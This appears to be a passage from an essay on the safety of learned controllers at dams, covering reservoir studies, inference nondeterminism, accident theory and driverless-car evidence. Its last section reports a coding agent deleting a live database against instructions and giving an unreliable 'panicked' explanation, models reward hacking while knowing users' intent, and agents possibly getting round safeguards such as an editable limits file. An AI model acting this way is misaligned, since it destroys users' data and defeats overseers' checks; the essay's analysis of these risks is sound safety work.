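They suggest a simple rule that replaces any outflow below the required minimum with that minimum. This would catch an outflow of minus 844, but not a command to release 200 when the dam needs to release 400, because 200 is a possible outflow.

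The learned part does less in their second design. It sets the weight given to each aim, such as low water or steady releases, and an ordinary program then calculates the outflow within fixed limits. From the same low start, this design broke no limits. The fixed limits prevented impossible commands, but they did not make the remaining choices good. The water peaked only ten centimetres below the highest permitted level, while the original program kept it about 1.5 metres below.

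Researchers can simulate floods that no record contains. But earlier studies of the model in Hakoishi and Hitokoto's *Application of Dam Operation Model Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had tested it only on invented floods far larger than the dam's design flood, so nobody knew how it would handle real ones. Hakoishi and Hitokoto changed the score and the flood sizes used in training, then tried the model on recent floods.

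A model with a low average error can still be wrong at the peak of a flood. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (Holmberg, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to forecast water levels on the Mississippi from simulations of 2002 and 2008, and tested them on 2011, which had a historic flood. The median error was 0.31 feet, about nine centimetres. That is useful for many forecasts, but the invented dam survives its teams' flood with only six centimetres to spare. The test also gave the networks the correct hourly flow at the upstream end of each stretch, which a real forecaster would have to estimate.

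The controllers also need suitable information. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated dam in a set of tests for reinforcement learning. Once a day, its controller chose how much water to release, based on the water level, recent demand for water and the time of year. It had no measurement or forecast of the inflow. It beat four simple rules, one of which picked releases at random, but daily decisions are too infrequent for a dam that can fill in two hours.

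The tests of these controllers covered rather different conditions:

| Study | What the controller learned from | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 22 past floods, simulated with different starting levels and forecasts | Three other past floods and one unusually low start, but not the largest possible flood |
| Kristjansen and colleagues | Three 3-day periods in 2018 | The same three periods, including high and low seas, with average inflow from streams |
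| Sseguya and Jun | 30 years of daily records | Days of high inflow within the records |
| Salaorni and colleagues | A simulated dam with daily decisions | 13 simulated years |

All four sets of results come from simulations. In the Danish simulations, the learned controllers kept the water in its safe range all the time, while fixed rules did so only 63% to 82% of the time. But under the fixed rules the water never left the range by more than two centimetres, and those rules ignored the weather forecast that the learned controllers used. The model of the fjord also assumes a flat surface, although strong wind can make sensor readings differ by 70 centimetres and the safe range is only 25 centimetres wide.

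### Different answers to the same prompt

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score. Users can let it pick at random among high-scoring tokens, or set a value called the temperature to zero so that it always picks the highest-scoring one. Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different answers.

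Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City.

The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

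A server processes requests from many users in groups, and the size of a group can change the order in which the server adds numbers. This slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the model may choose a different one, and everything it writes afterwards can differ. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the group's size. The model then gave 1,000 identical answers to the same prompt, although it ran more slowly.

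If a dam's owner used such a model through a shared service, strangers' requests would become part of the dam's operating environment. A tester might also miss a rare answer. If eight runs in 1,000 lead to a dangerous command, 100 repeats of the test have a 45% chance of all looking safe, and a tester needs about 370 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the danger. An owner can make tests and accidents reproducible by running the model on a dedicated computer with a fixed order of addition. But the model may still give a very different answer if one reading changes slightly, and may give the same wrong answer every time.

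### Whether accidents with AI are normal

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. They argue that AI models are already complex, because nobody can directly work out what a large network will do with a new input. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and people could check the result of each one. A single network now does the whole job, so there are no separate steps at which people could catch an early error.

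In 2023 they did not think AI models were tightly coupled yet, but they expected developers to connect more of them directly to one another and to equipment. They added that AI models, unlike nuclear reactors, are easy to obtain, so many more groups can deploy them badly. The models are also incomplete, because they work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often do worse on new kinds of data. They therefore concluded that a normal accident involving AI is only a matter of time.

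The argument is persuasive for a large network that commands equipment directly, but it doesn't show that every use of AI is equally dangerous. A network with millions of numbers can be loosely coupled to the river if it only suggests a plan and the water takes hours to rise. Bianchi and colleagues propose a confirmation screen to loosen the coupling between a language model and a car's controls. That works when one person has one request to consider, but Waymo's confirmation requests piled up when San Francisco lost power.

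In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue from past disasters that good scores for a model are necessary but cannot establish that the system around it is safe. AUC is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another. The reservoir at the invented dam can fill in two hours, and a controller that gives the right command in 99.9% of hours is still wrong for about nine hours a year.

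A health care model in the United States chose patients for extra help by using the cost of their care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spent less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure was causing it.

Bianchi and colleagues stress interactions that nobody can predict, but Kroll and colleagues say that people usually knew about the dangers behind famous disasters and did not act. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend senior staff with responsibility for safety, requirements that people can trace to a decision, and rewards for employees who look hard for problems. The Daecheong study supports them on one point, since the low starting levels were in the records. But it took a test to find the figure of minus 844, because nobody could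 have read it from the network's numbers. An owner needs both the test and someone with the authority to act on the result.

#### Putting the learned part inside a control loop

Instead of trying to make the model perfect, Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, advises designers to expect it to fail and to examine the safeguards around it. He adapts seven lessons from Leveson, who developed STPA. Four conditions for a working controller make a practical checklist for the controller trained on electricity sales:

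- It needs a goal that includes the safety limits, so a score based only on money is unsuitable.
- It must be able to act on the process, which means that it needs working gates and enough time to open them.
- It must be able to observe the process. A level sensor cannot show whether people are standing in the river.
- It needs an adequate model of the process, and the people supervising it need to understand how the learned part behaves.

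Dobbe applies the same thinking to a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road. US investigators found that the car's system was not designed to identify crossing traffic, and that it let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Designers can improve such a system, or allow it to operate only where its errors cannot cause a crash.

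A dam's owner could similarly use the learned controller only while the readings stay within the range of its training data, and switch to a simpler controller outside it. At Daecheong, this rule would have rejected the low start. It would be less useful for unfamiliar combinations, such as an ordinary level and inflow while one gate is stuck. The designers would have to check the condition of the gates too.

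Dobbe also recommends regular audits, incident investigations and a way for staff to report problems without fear of punishment. He warns that his proposals are not easy to apply, because the flexibility of AI makes it hard to say what a system must never do. If nobody can say what a learned gate controller must never do, the owner has a good reason not to install one.

### The case for learned components

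Judging a learned system fairly also means comparing it with the people and ordinary programs it would replace. A network doesn't get tired, and it can respond to 20 dams at once. Engineers can record everything it does, find its mistakes and retrain it. Retraining improves every copy, whereas a human operator who learns from a mistake improves only their own work.

Driverless cars provide the best evidence because they combine learned components with ordinary code and have driven many miles among the public. In a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Per mile, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

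Most of the researchers work for Waymo, but the company's crash reports are public, so others can check much of the analysis. The cars haven't driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers have about one fatality for every 80 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over the same distance. The comparison also covers only the cities and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate.

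Still, a large reduction in serious crashes is strong evidence that a system with learned components can be safer than people at a difficult task. Unpredictability alone is a poor reason for an owner to reject every learned component, because human operators cannot be fully predicted either, as the missed alarms at Braskereidfoss show.

A network that operates a dam is harder to improve from experience than one that drives a car. Waymo's fleet can meet more difficult situations in a week than a dam meets in decades, so its engineers quickly get examples for retraining. Most mistakes by a car also harm few people, whereas the most useful training example from a dam may be its collapse. Owners could pool records from many dams, but a network trained mainly on large reservoirs may respond too slowly at a small one.

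The evidence therefore favours a limited role for learned components at dams. A learned controller could plan releases on ordinary days, when mistakes do little harm and data are plentiful. In an extreme flood, an independent override could open the gates without using the network. The owner would then need evidence of how the override performs in the worst cases and how the network performs in the rest.

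### Agents that take actions of their own

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, to complete a task. Its designers do not list the actions in advance. In 2025 and 2026, agents deleted data or reached outside systems while working on tasks people had given them.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying it out, had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating the databases that agents use for development from those that hold live data, which protects the live data regardless of why an agent deletes a database.

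When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of what happened, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any action. Records of the agent's commands and repeated trials in the same conditions are better evidence.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported that some agents had obtained high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the task. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. METR concluded that the models could identify what users wanted but did not act accordingly. This looks like the problem with the power-selling controller, which was trained on a score that left out part of what the owner wanted.

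It is reasonable to call these events accidents if the word means that no person intended the harm. They can also happen without the agent wishing to hurt anyone. But the word can mislead an engineer who has to estimate whether a safeguard will hold. What a sensor protects has no effect on whether driftwood jams it. An agent, however, may try one action after another until something works, and if a safeguard keeps it from a high score, one of those actions may be to get round the safeguard.

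The engineer therefore cannot treat the agent's behaviour and the safeguard's failure as independent and multiply their probabilities. In this respect, the agent is more like an intruder than a worn motor, even though nobody meant any harm. At the invented dam, a maximum gate opening stored in a settings file offers little protection if the agent can edit the file. The float wired directly to the gate motors offers more, provided the agent cannot reach any computer that can switch it off.
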